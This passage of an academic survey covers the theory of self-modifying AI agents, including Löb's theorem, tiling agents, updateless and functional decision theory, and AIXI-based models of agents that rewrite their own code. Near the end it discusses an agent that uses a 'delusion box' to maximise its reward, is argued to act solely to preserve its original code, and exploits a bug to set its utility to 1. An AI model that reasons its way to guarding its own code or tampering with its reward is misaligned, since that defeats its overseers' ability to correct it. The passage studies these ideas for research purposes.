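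In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes an even simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same formal system, S, as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, but it still cannot conclude that the sentence is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it knows in advance that the proof will pass.

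In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares argued that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. They also found a stranger difficulty in the target theorem. A Gödel machine cannot prove that S is consistent, so it cannot prove that its verifier will never accept a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible program. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

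That conclusion is too strong for the example with the 3-part motor. After a day's delay, even the best possible program would make at most 295 parts, so it doesn't matter how the machine might adopt that program. But the example works only because the new program never changes again. If the new program kept a proof searcher, the machine would have to show that no later rewrite would reduce output, and its only assurance would be that a verifier had accepted a proof.

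### Weaker successors and restricted trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proofs because, like Nesov, he was worried about small risks that accumulate over many changes. Statistical tests leave such a risk with each change, whereas a proof adds none if its axioms are true.

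One remedy is to let each successor use a slightly weaker system. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares, who describe this remedy, point out that the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before its successors reach T₀. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

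Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he suspects is unavoidable.

Fallenstein found a more promising sequence of systems, in which each system trusts the next one about a restricted class of statements. These statements claim that something holds for every number n, and a finite calculation can check the claim for any single n. An example is "for every n, the motor does not break by day n". Every system in the sequence proves only true statements, and the sequence never ends, so an agent can approve an unlimited series of rewrites.

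Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of utilities in this restricted form. Suppose each day's utility is between 0 and 1, and the days have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. After four days, the remaining days can add at most 1/8. If the new act has earned 1.5 by then, its total is at most 1.625. If the default act has earned 1.7 after six days, the new act cannot be as good. The claim that the new act is at least as good as the default is true exactly when no finite comparison of this kind refutes it. The method requires the utilities and weights to be computable.

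These remedies are for agents that rely on proofs. In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call their extension to probabilities and expected utility "very crude" and say that the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents remains open. New information may change a probability, but it does not invalidate a proof. A machine may judge a setting safe with probability 0.99, then lower that to 0.4 when it learns that the motor is old. A predecessor with different information therefore cannot simply adopt its successor's judgement that a setting is probably safe. Yudkowsky added that agents with limited computing power cannot find the best option, that accepting any option that is good enough is too weak a rule, and that Schmidhuber's rule for swapping programs is underspecified.

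One reader of the announcement doubted that the work was relevant to real AI. He suggested that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, and that there might be billions of equally likely models. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of the things the first economy valued for their own sake. He did not claim his model was realistic, but he thought someone who could not solve the simplified problem was very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He compared this to chess, saying that people who can't describe how to play perfectly given unlimited computing power have not understood the game.

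### The procrastination paradox

A designer might try to avoid the obstacle by adding an axiom that S's own theorems, including those that use the new axiom, are true. But by Löb's theorem the enlarged system would prove every sentence. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent has a default act, such as doing nothing. With this axiom, the agent could prove that every other act is at least as good as the default, so it could justify any act.

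They also give an example, the procrastination paradox, that does not depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or leave its program unchanged until the next day.

- On day 1, the agent considers waiting. Tomorrow it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. It trusts its own reasoning, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, and it waits.
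- On day 2, the agent is in the same situation, uses the same argument and waits again.
- On day 1,000, it is still waiting, for the same reason.

The agent never presses the button. Each day it accepts a conclusion only because it expects to have a good reason for the same conclusion tomorrow.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC avoids this mistake. It cannot prove that its reasoning tomorrow will be reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. An agent needs enough trust in its own reasoning to accept safe rewrites, but not so much that it can put off its task forever. Fallenstein's restricted form of trust does not cover the argument for waiting, because no finite calculation could refute the claim that someone will press the button one day.

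Using probabilities does not automatically help. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, partly to avoid Löb's theorem. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it still faces almost the same procrastination paradox.

### A different problem from the recursion

The Löbian obstacle differs from the infinite recursion that Yudkowsky described in 2006. Weaver's assistant proves one sentence and stops. It cannot modify itself and has no successor, so there is no endless chain of calculations, but the machine still cannot rely on the assistant's report. The pseudocode in case 4, by contrast, calls itself forever without ever attempting a proof.

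The obstacle would remain even if a fixed last day ended the recursion. Suppose the machine will install one successor tonight and the owner will scrap that successor tomorrow. If the successor relies on proofs too long for the machine to check beforehand, the machine still needs a reason to trust them.

The two problems do overlap in the repair to case 4, which assumes that program q picks the better option. A machine that relies on proofs has to prove this, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle if q acts on proofs in the same system. An axiom of self-trust would supply the missing step, but it would also introduce the errors described above. With such an axiom, the agent with the button ends up like the machine in case 3 that installs a fresh copy of itself every day. Its estimates always agree, but it never does its task.

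### Assertibility instead of provability

Weaver proposes a weaker kind of trust. He adds the term "assertible" to the formal system. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. One of his axioms is that every true sentence is assertible, on the grounds that anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one. He leaves out the reverse principle, that every assertible sentence is true. Accepting that principle would mean trusting all proofs at once, including proofs that use it, which could make it circular.

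Omitting the reverse principle blocks a paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". Suppose L is true. Then L is not assertible, but by the axiom it is also assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false. With the reverse principle, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is what L states, so L would also be true. Without the principle, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false. For sentences about assertibility, Weaver also has to give up the rule that every sentence is either true or false, because that rule would cause trouble too.

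The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if proving a sentence permits an act, proving that the sentence is assertible permits it too. When the assistant reports a proof of a sentence, the machine can conclude that the sentence is assertible, and it may act without checking the proof. This is reasonably safe for statements of arithmetic. Weaver proves that if the original system's axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible.

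He considers it much harder to approve a successor that acts independently, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. One option is to let the successor think but not act, which turns it into an assistant. Otherwise, each delegation adds a layer of assertibility that the first agent must accept. If the successor proves that its goal is assertible, the first agent can prove only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible.

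If the first agent accepted seven layers, the chain would run out after a few successors, much as the chain from T₇ does. Weaver avoids this by using unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one more than the next. No ordinary whole number can start an endless descent, but any finite part of the list is consistent. A proof uses only a finite part, so the agents never derive a contradiction from the list. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large, unspecified number. All the agents use the same formal system, but only because none of them knows how many layers are left. Weaver doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

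### Trust between expected utility maximisers

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that some expected utility maximisers would. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the act an agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

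Their first result is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as Savage's ideal planner does. They assume that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes a self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption is necessary because otherwise the environment could reward agents for changing their code, as the sponsor did by paying patients to use Maximin. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, so the agent never has to decide whether to trust a later version of itself.

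Demski and colleagues prefer an agent that considers each choice separately, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.8, pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red. It would accept a modification that made it press green both times. A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent's separate choices are already coordinated. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it nearly assumes the trust they wanted to explain.

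In their third result, the agent has more to work out, because it knows which decision rule it follows but not necessarily which acts the rule will select. Suppose the workshop machine can rewire itself today to lock in tomorrow's setting. The fast setting has an expected output of 1.2 parts and the slow setting 1. If the machine expects to get at least 1.2 parts by leaving tomorrow's choice open, it has no reason to rewire itself. The proof follows the same reasoning, but also assumes that rewiring brings no benefit beyond the act it forces, and that the best choice tomorrow does not conflict with the best choice today.

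The crucial assumption is that the agent never underestimates its later choice. If the machine expected only 1.1 parts from an open choice, rewiring would look better by 0.1. Demski and colleagues admit that this is a strong requirement and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also note that the agent needs probabilities about its own expected utilities, and that such self-reference has limits, which their sketch does not deal with.

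A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the crucial assumption. It shows that an error in the agent's estimate carries over to the final result without growing. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most 0.1, no modification can look more than 0.1 better than making no change. This apparent advantage would disappear completely only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned, for every later choice that a modification could affect.

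The third theorem also severely restricts self-modification. Each modification fixes one later act and cannot lead to another modification. Demski and colleagues explain that including every possible change of policy among the acts would cause a "recursive explosion". They also assume that a policy's modifications eventually lead to one definite pattern of behaviour, which excludes endless loops. The proofs avoid Löb's theorem because these assumptions exclude the recursion.

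The agents in these theorems also find the best option without using any time or computing power, so a faster evaluator would not help them. Demski and colleagues want to extend the theory to agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. They propose starting from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that bases its commitments on what it believed at the start.

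## Agents that know their own source code, from 2009

The agents in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's proofs follow updateless decision theory, which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai considers an agent that can read its own source code S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai wants to know what S should be, and running S does not answer that. He replaces the usual question of which act the agent should perform with the question of which output its program should have.

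The difference matters because an act happens at one place and time, while a program may run in many places. Any computer that runs S on the input X gets the same output. If a copy of the agent runs S on X, or someone runs S on X to predict the agent, the agent's choice of output determines that run's output too.

### Dai's procedure

Dai's design for S has four steps:

1. The designers give S a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which describes a way the universe might work. They also give it a utility function over the programs' execution histories, which are complete records of what the programs do when they run.
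2. S looks inside these programs for places where they call S with the input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S supposes that all those calls return Y and estimates how the programs would then run. This gives a probability P_Y for each combination of histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on.
4. S returns the output Y with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …).

The last step is the expected utility formula with outputs in place of acts. The supposition in step 3 also affects programs that do not contain S. If another program always returns the same output as S, or just the first bit of that output, supposing that S returns Y also determines that program's result.

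We can apply the procedure to case 4, in which the workshop machine can make one part and stop, or install a copy of its own program. The machine's world is this program:

```
world():
    output = S("make or install?")
    if output is "make a part and stop":
        make a part
        stop
    if output is "install a copy of S":
        world()
```

If S returns "make a part and stop", the history contains one part and has value 1. If S returns "install a copy of S", the copy receives the same input and returns the same output, so the installation repeats forever and the history contains no parts and has value 0. S should therefore return "make a part and stop". The pseudocode in case 4 had to compute the copy's choice before its own. Here, supposing an output for S also fixes the copy's output, so S never calls itself.

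This works because the copy receives the same input. If the input included the date, supposing an output for Monday would not determine the output for Tuesday. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that supposes a whole policy, such as "install a copy until Friday, then make a part".

The agent still has to predict what a successor with a different program will do. Dai leaves such predictions to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which he does not specify. He calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and his use of expected utility for it a placeholder. A second open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

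### Choosing without updating

Dai tests the procedure on counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and its utility equals its final balance. If the predictor is always right, the two outputs for the input "heads" are worth:

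pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

An agent that first updated on seeing heads would give tails a probability of zero and keep its $100. Dai's agent pays, because the predictor's result in the tails case depends on what S returns for "heads". It would pay as long as the predictor were right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. The theory is called "updateless" because it doesn't discard cases like tails after the agent sees heads. It can still reproduce Bayesian updating in ordinary problems. For an urn with five red and five white balls, the agent should give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after a red ball is removed.

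*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) expresses a similar idea with causal graphs. One node represents the output of an abstract computation, with arrows to every physical system that carries it out. In Newcomb's problem, this node influences both the agent's choice and the predictor's. If the predictor is right nine times out of ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 if the computation returns "take only the closed box" and $101,000 if it returns "take both". A causal decision theorist treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should see itself as choosing its algorithm's output, not just its physical act.

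### The five-and-ten problem

These theories require the agent to suppose mathematically impossible things. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so to evaluate any other output, the agent has to ask what would follow from a false mathematical statement. Yudkowsky accepts that the agent must imagine logically impossible worlds, but says it does not know they are impossible until it has decided.

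An agent with enough knowledge of its own code might find out what it will do before it finishes deciding. If it is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any result given A is 0/0, which is undefined. Ordinary logic defines "if A, then B" when A is false, but makes it true whatever B is. If the machine does not install a copy, then "if it installs a copy, it makes a million parts" is true, and so is "if it installs a copy, it makes none".

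In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show how this can mislead an agent even when its choice is very easy. The agent can take $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. Its program A searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, the agent gets x, and if A returns 10, the agent gets y", with x greater than y. A returns 5 if it finds such a proof, and 10 if the search ends without one.

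The search can succeed, which is surprising because the agent gets whichever bill it takes. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, the agent gets 5, and if A returns 10, the agent gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent can find. The agent finds it and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10.
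3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can establish this by examining the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P.
5. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error, since P is true, but P is true only because the agent takes the $5 after proving it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because a longer search is what lets the agent find the proof. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for limited searches, based on Andrew Critch's work.

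The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet and the limit is high enough, each finds the proof and cooperates.

A natural repair is for the agent to search for any proof about what the two acts lead to, starting with the shortest. In this example, it would quickly prove that taking 10 leads to $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and do not get much longer when the world is harder to predict. If a complicated program produced the same payoffs, the spurious proof might be the shortest.

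Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that searches for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second best, and so on, and adopts the first it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds that taking the $10 bill leads to $10, so it takes the bill. A proof that the algorithm would not take the $10 could not cause the same error, because it would imply that taking the $10 leads to the best outcome, which would give the algorithm a reason to take it.

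However, the algorithm needs a halting oracle to determine when no proof exists, and it can only use policies whose outcomes are provable. It can also produce wrong recommendations for other programs. If a program always returns "low", every statement about what would happen if it returned "medium" is provable, so the algorithm may conclude that "medium" is best even when "high" would yield higher utility.

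Another remedy is the "chicken rule", which came up in a Less Wrong discussion of the five-and-ten problem. If the agent proves that it will take one action, it takes a different one. This is the earlier diagonal program, used deliberately. A formal system that proves only true statements can never prove what such an agent will do, so the agent cannot derive worthless conclusions from a proof that it won't take the $10. Garrabrant warned that the rule could fail if the agent's method of finding proofs had gaps. The agent might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", so the rule would not apply.

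### Acting at random now and then

An agent that knows its program perfectly can still be a little unsure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty, which might seem to make the agent safe, doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects disaster if it turns right, because a damaged robot would do many other harmful things. That expectation may be its only reason for turning left.

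They also consider an agent that really does take each act with some small probability and cannot predict when. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem 1,000 times and, with probability 0.01 each time, picks the bill it thinks is worse. Even if it starts by believing that the $10 bill will bring it nothing, it will take that bill about ten times and get $10 each time. Once it has learned this, it earns an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = $9.95 a round, so continued exploration costs it 5 cents a round.

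Randomness can also end a chain of simulations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that decide how to treat an opponent by running the opponent's code. Two such programs would simulate each other forever unless each sometimes acts without simulating. If the chance of this is 10% at each level, the chain has about a 1 in 200 chance of going beyond 50 levels.

But some experiments are irreversible. In the Less Wrong discussion, Garrabrant noted that an exploring agent will sometimes do things like shut itself off. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each day, it has about a 5 per cent chance of still running after 300 days. For the workshop machine, installing the evaluator with the wrong comparison sign would be an equally serious experiment, since the new evaluator might reject every repair. Garrabrant suggested that an agent could instead simulate worlds in which its random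 numbers had come out differently, and learn from those. This works well only if the environment does not also learn from the simulated worlds.

A random act can also have different results from the same act adopted as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or might excuse it as an anomaly. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing pays, and made it a policy, would not get the job.

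### What a causal decision theorist would become

If updateless or timeless decision theory is better, we might expect a causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself to adopt it. Yudkowsky argues that it would do so on a large class of problems. Suppose the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor has not yet examined it. If the agent rewrites itself to take only the closed box, this will cause the predictor to put a million dollars in that box. By the agent's own causal reasoning, the rewrite is worth $1,000,000 and keeping its present program is worth $1,000.

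If the agent does not know which problem of this kind it will face, Yudkowsky thinks it would adopt the general rule of making whatever decision brings the best result for agents who make that decision. He restricts the argument to problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. This excludes cases like the sponsor who pays patients to use Maximin. The argument also assumes that the agent places no value on keeping its present way of thinking.

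Yudkowsky wrote that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the expected utility of abstract decision algorithms, so he could only compare algorithms on specific problems. These comparisons avoid the recursion of case 4 because each problem's description already includes the outcome of each decision.

Soares and Fallenstein show that whether an agent would rewrite itself can depend on when it gets the chance. Suppose a causal decision theorist will be copied, and the two copies will then play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies would inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. Just after the copying, it would refuse the same rewrite, because it now regards the other copy's choice as independent of its own. If the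 other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever p is. Its preferences are the same at both times, but it holds different facts fixed when it imagines changing its program.

They then give a case in which a rewrite would help the agent, but a causal decision theorist would never make it:

1. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and can predict the agent perfectly from it.
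2. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it.
3. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.
4. After the researcher has obtained the code, but before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this opportunity and takes it into account.

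The agent's causal reasoning gives this table, in millions of dollars:

| Agent's choice | Researcher predicts that the agent will pay | Researcher predicts that the agent will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present program | −100 | 0 |
| Install the refusal | −150 | 0 |

The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer change. The agent therefore concludes that the rewrite cannot improve the result and may cost an extra $50 million, so it keeps its present program. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of this prediction would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

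An agent that chooses its program's output reasons differently. If its program returns "install the refusal", so does the program the researcher is examining, and the virus is never released. If its program returns "keep the present program", the agent loses $100 million. The agent therefore installs the refusal.

Yudkowsky's claim about a large class of problems still holds whenever the predictor examines the agent after the rewrite. But the blackmail case is a counterexample to his further claim that the causal agent would transform itself "wholly" into one that makes the best decision on every problem of his restricted kind. A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself on Monday will handle predictions based on its new code, but not predictions based on the code it had on Sunday. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot rely on an agent to replace a poor decision theory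 with a satisfactory one.

### Schwarz's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later defended functional decision theory, which tells an agent to consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. You know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because someone who would refuse probably would not have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot change that.

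The commenter artifax replied that someone who followed functional decision theory could never be in this situation if the blackmailer's predictions were perfect. If the predictions were very good but imperfect, artifax argued, followers would seldom be in it and would still do better overall. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer was fallible. He agreed that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average than selfish causal decision theorists. But he thinks a fairer test compares how well people do in each decision problem, however they came to face it, and he admitted he could not prove this.

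The comparison of averages also depends on the stakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000, and the blackmailer is wrong 1 per cent of the time. People who would pay lose an average of 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, while people who would refuse lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. Functional decision theory should then recommend paying. Refusing has the better average only if the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent, so Schwarz's example needs a blackmailer at least that reliable.

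Another defender, dxu, argued on Less Wrong that someone facing blackmail cannot assume they are real. They may be the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, in which case refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also suggested another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep causal decision theory and give the agent enough pride that it would rather be ruined than submit. This changes the utility function instead of the evaluator. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem almost never arises in a world like ours.

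His technical objection is harder to answer. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If functional decision theory made suppositions this way, every option would lead to every outcome, as in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent instead keeps believing basic arithmetic while supposing that its program returns a different output, its probabilities may break the usual rules. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had not explained how to calculate with such suppositions.

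Schwarz asked why the agent could not suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option. Such agents are possible, so the supposition is not a mathematical falsehood. But an agent that had read its own code and worked out its choice would know that it was not that kind of agent. It would also still need a rule for deciding which other facts to hold fixed.

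## Self-modification as a choice among named policies, from 2011

The theorist who sets up a decision problem can specify what each possible successor would do, even if the agent in the problem could not work this out. Switching to a new program is then an ordinary option with definite consequences. From 2011 onwards, several researchers built models of this kind, starting from AIXI. These models are the strongest argument that expected utility theory can represent self-modification.

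### Code that the environment can change

AIXI cannot represent installing a successor, because its formula assumes that AIXI will make every later choice itself. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) describes an agent based closely on AIXI that can modify its own code. In this model, the environment can read the agent's description but cannot change it. Orseau and Ring used a test called the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether various agents would choose to modify themselves in ways that harm them.

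In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment overwrite the code as well. Each action a has three parts: something the agent does in the world, a program for a "delusion box" that can replace the agent's observations, and the text of the program that should run next. The environment replies with an observation and a text c, which may differ from the text the agent submitted. If h is the history before the action and h′ the history after the reply, the value of the action is

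v(h, a) = Σ ρ(reply | h, a) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], summed over all replies.

Here ρ gives the agent's probabilities, u is its utility function and w is the weight of that time step. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over the next actions, whereas this one uses c(h′), the action that the program c selects when it runs. If c is a bad program, the formula includes the results of its bad choices.

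The term c(h′) can also bring back the recursion of case 4. If c is the agent's original text, finding c(h′) means carrying out the same evaluation one step later. If the agent always looks m steps ahead, each evaluation reaches one step further into the future than the one before, so the chain never ends. In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment stores the text, but an external device, which they describe as infinitely fast or an oracle, executes it. Speed alone would not end the chain, so the formula needs something else to determine what the text does.

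The model can also represent changes that the agent does not choose. Ring and Orseau consider a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to zero. Suppose the only programs that can run are the simpleton and an agent that maximises reward. The agent can use the delusion box to give itself the highest reward at every step, so the only thing it can lose is its program. They argue that an ideal agent would then behave exactly like one whose sole goal is to keep its original code.

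An agent with that goal may stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. Once the agent is confident of this, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

In 2012 Orseau and Ring dropped the external device. They proposed a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space.

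### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asked whether an agent with a good utility function might exchange it for one that is easier to satisfy. He defined a policy π as a function that takes the history h and returns two things: the next act a′ and the policy π′ that will choose after it. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′).

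The discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. The term v(π′, ha′) is an average over the observations that may follow the act. Hibbard's ideal agent uses a policy π* that always picks the best pair of act and next policy. If several pairs are equally good and one of them keeps π*, the agent picks that one.

Hibbard proved that π* never replaces itself:

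1. Suppose that after some history π* installs a different policy, π′. Because π* keeps itself in a tie, π′ must be strictly better.
2. The value of π′ before the next observation is an average of its values after the possible observations. So there must be some observation after which π′ does better than π*.
3. After that observation, however, π* picks the best of all pairs of act and next policy, so π′ cannot do better. This contradicts step 2.

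According to Hibbard, the agent can still improve its predictions under this result, because it draws them from the whole history, so learning is already part of the framework. The same policy can lead to different actions as evidence comes in, so a machine that learns next month's weather patterns has not modified itself in this sense.

Hibbard observed that Schmidhuber's agents, and Orseau and Ring's, change their programs "for some unalterable program execution hardware". His own proof depends on a similar assumption, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and it leaves the agent's physical implementation out of the model. The proof therefore does not apply to a machine that might damage its own processor or move to a faster one. He suggested that an agent could evaluate such changes if its model of the environment included a model of its own implementation.

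His definition is also circular, because the policy π* is the best choice from a set that already contains π*, and the value of π* depends on what it chooses. Hibbard required the set to contain such a policy but did not prove that one exists.

### Why policies need names

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed this circularity. Their model has four components:

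- a finite set of world actions, such as "work" and "idle";
- a finite set of percepts, which the environment can send to the agent;
- a set of names;
- a function ι (the Greek letter iota) that assigns a policy to each name.

At each step, the agent chooses a world action and the name of a policy. The world action affects the environment, which returns a percept. The named policy then takes the whole history and returns the next action and name. An agent keeps its present policy by choosing that policy's name.

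The names are necessary because a set of policies cannot contain every rule for choosing among its own members. Suppose there are two world actions and three names, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of an action and a name. A rule that depends only on the last name chosen specifies one of these pairs for each of the three names, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 such rules. The three names can stand for at most three of them. Adding names makes the shortage worse, since 216 names would give 432 pairs and 432²¹⁶ rules.

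If the agent chose policies directly, every rule would have to be a member of the set it chooses from. Even an infinite set cannot satisfy this condition. For any subset of the policies, there is a rule that works if the last policy chosen belongs to the subset and idles if it does not. There are therefore at least as many rules as subsets and, by Cantor's theorem, more subsets than policies. If |Π| is the number of policies, it would have to satisfy

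|Π| ≥ 2^|Π| > |Π|,

which is impossible.

A name avoids the contradiction because it need not contain the policy it stands for. A policy can return its own name, much as Kleene's program can write out its own text. Everitt and colleagues suggest using computer programs as the names and an interpreter, which runs a program's text, as ι. Some policies then have no name, so the agent cannot install them. This hardly limits a real machine, since it could not run a policy that no program computes.

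But the best policy might not have a name, so Everitt and colleagues show how to add one. They first find the best policy over world actions, ignoring self-modification. Such a policy exists by a standard theorem. They then create a new name, p*, for the policy that always takes the best world action and chooses p* again. Adding this name enlarges the set of possible policies, because agents can now choose from more pairs of a world action and a policy name, but p* is still optimal.

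As in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's first result, every series of successors has an equally good counterpart that never changes its policy, so no series can do better than p*. The definition of the optimal policy is no longer circular, because it comes from a problem without self-modification. In effect, Everitt and colleagues turn the series back into Savage's single plan.

This step relies on an assumption they call modification-independence. The agent's utility and the probabilities of the percepts may depend on which names it has chosen only through the world actions that follow. The assumption rules out cases in which someone responds to the agent's code, such as the sponsor of Maximin, Newcomb's predictor or the researcher with the virus.

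### Three ways to value a successor

Everitt and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The later agent then does whatever is best by that function. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

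They define three kinds of agent. Let u be the present utility function and u⁺ the one the agent installs, let π be the policy under evaluation and π⁺ the one that will choose next, and let E stand for the average over percepts. The value of an action is then:

- hedonistic: E[u⁺(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]
- ignorant: E[u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]
- realistic: E[u(h′) + γ · V(π⁺, h′)]

Each agent calculates V, the value of the steps that follow, differently. A hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function for every step, but predicts that it will make all later choices with its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function for every step, but predicts the choices its successor will make.

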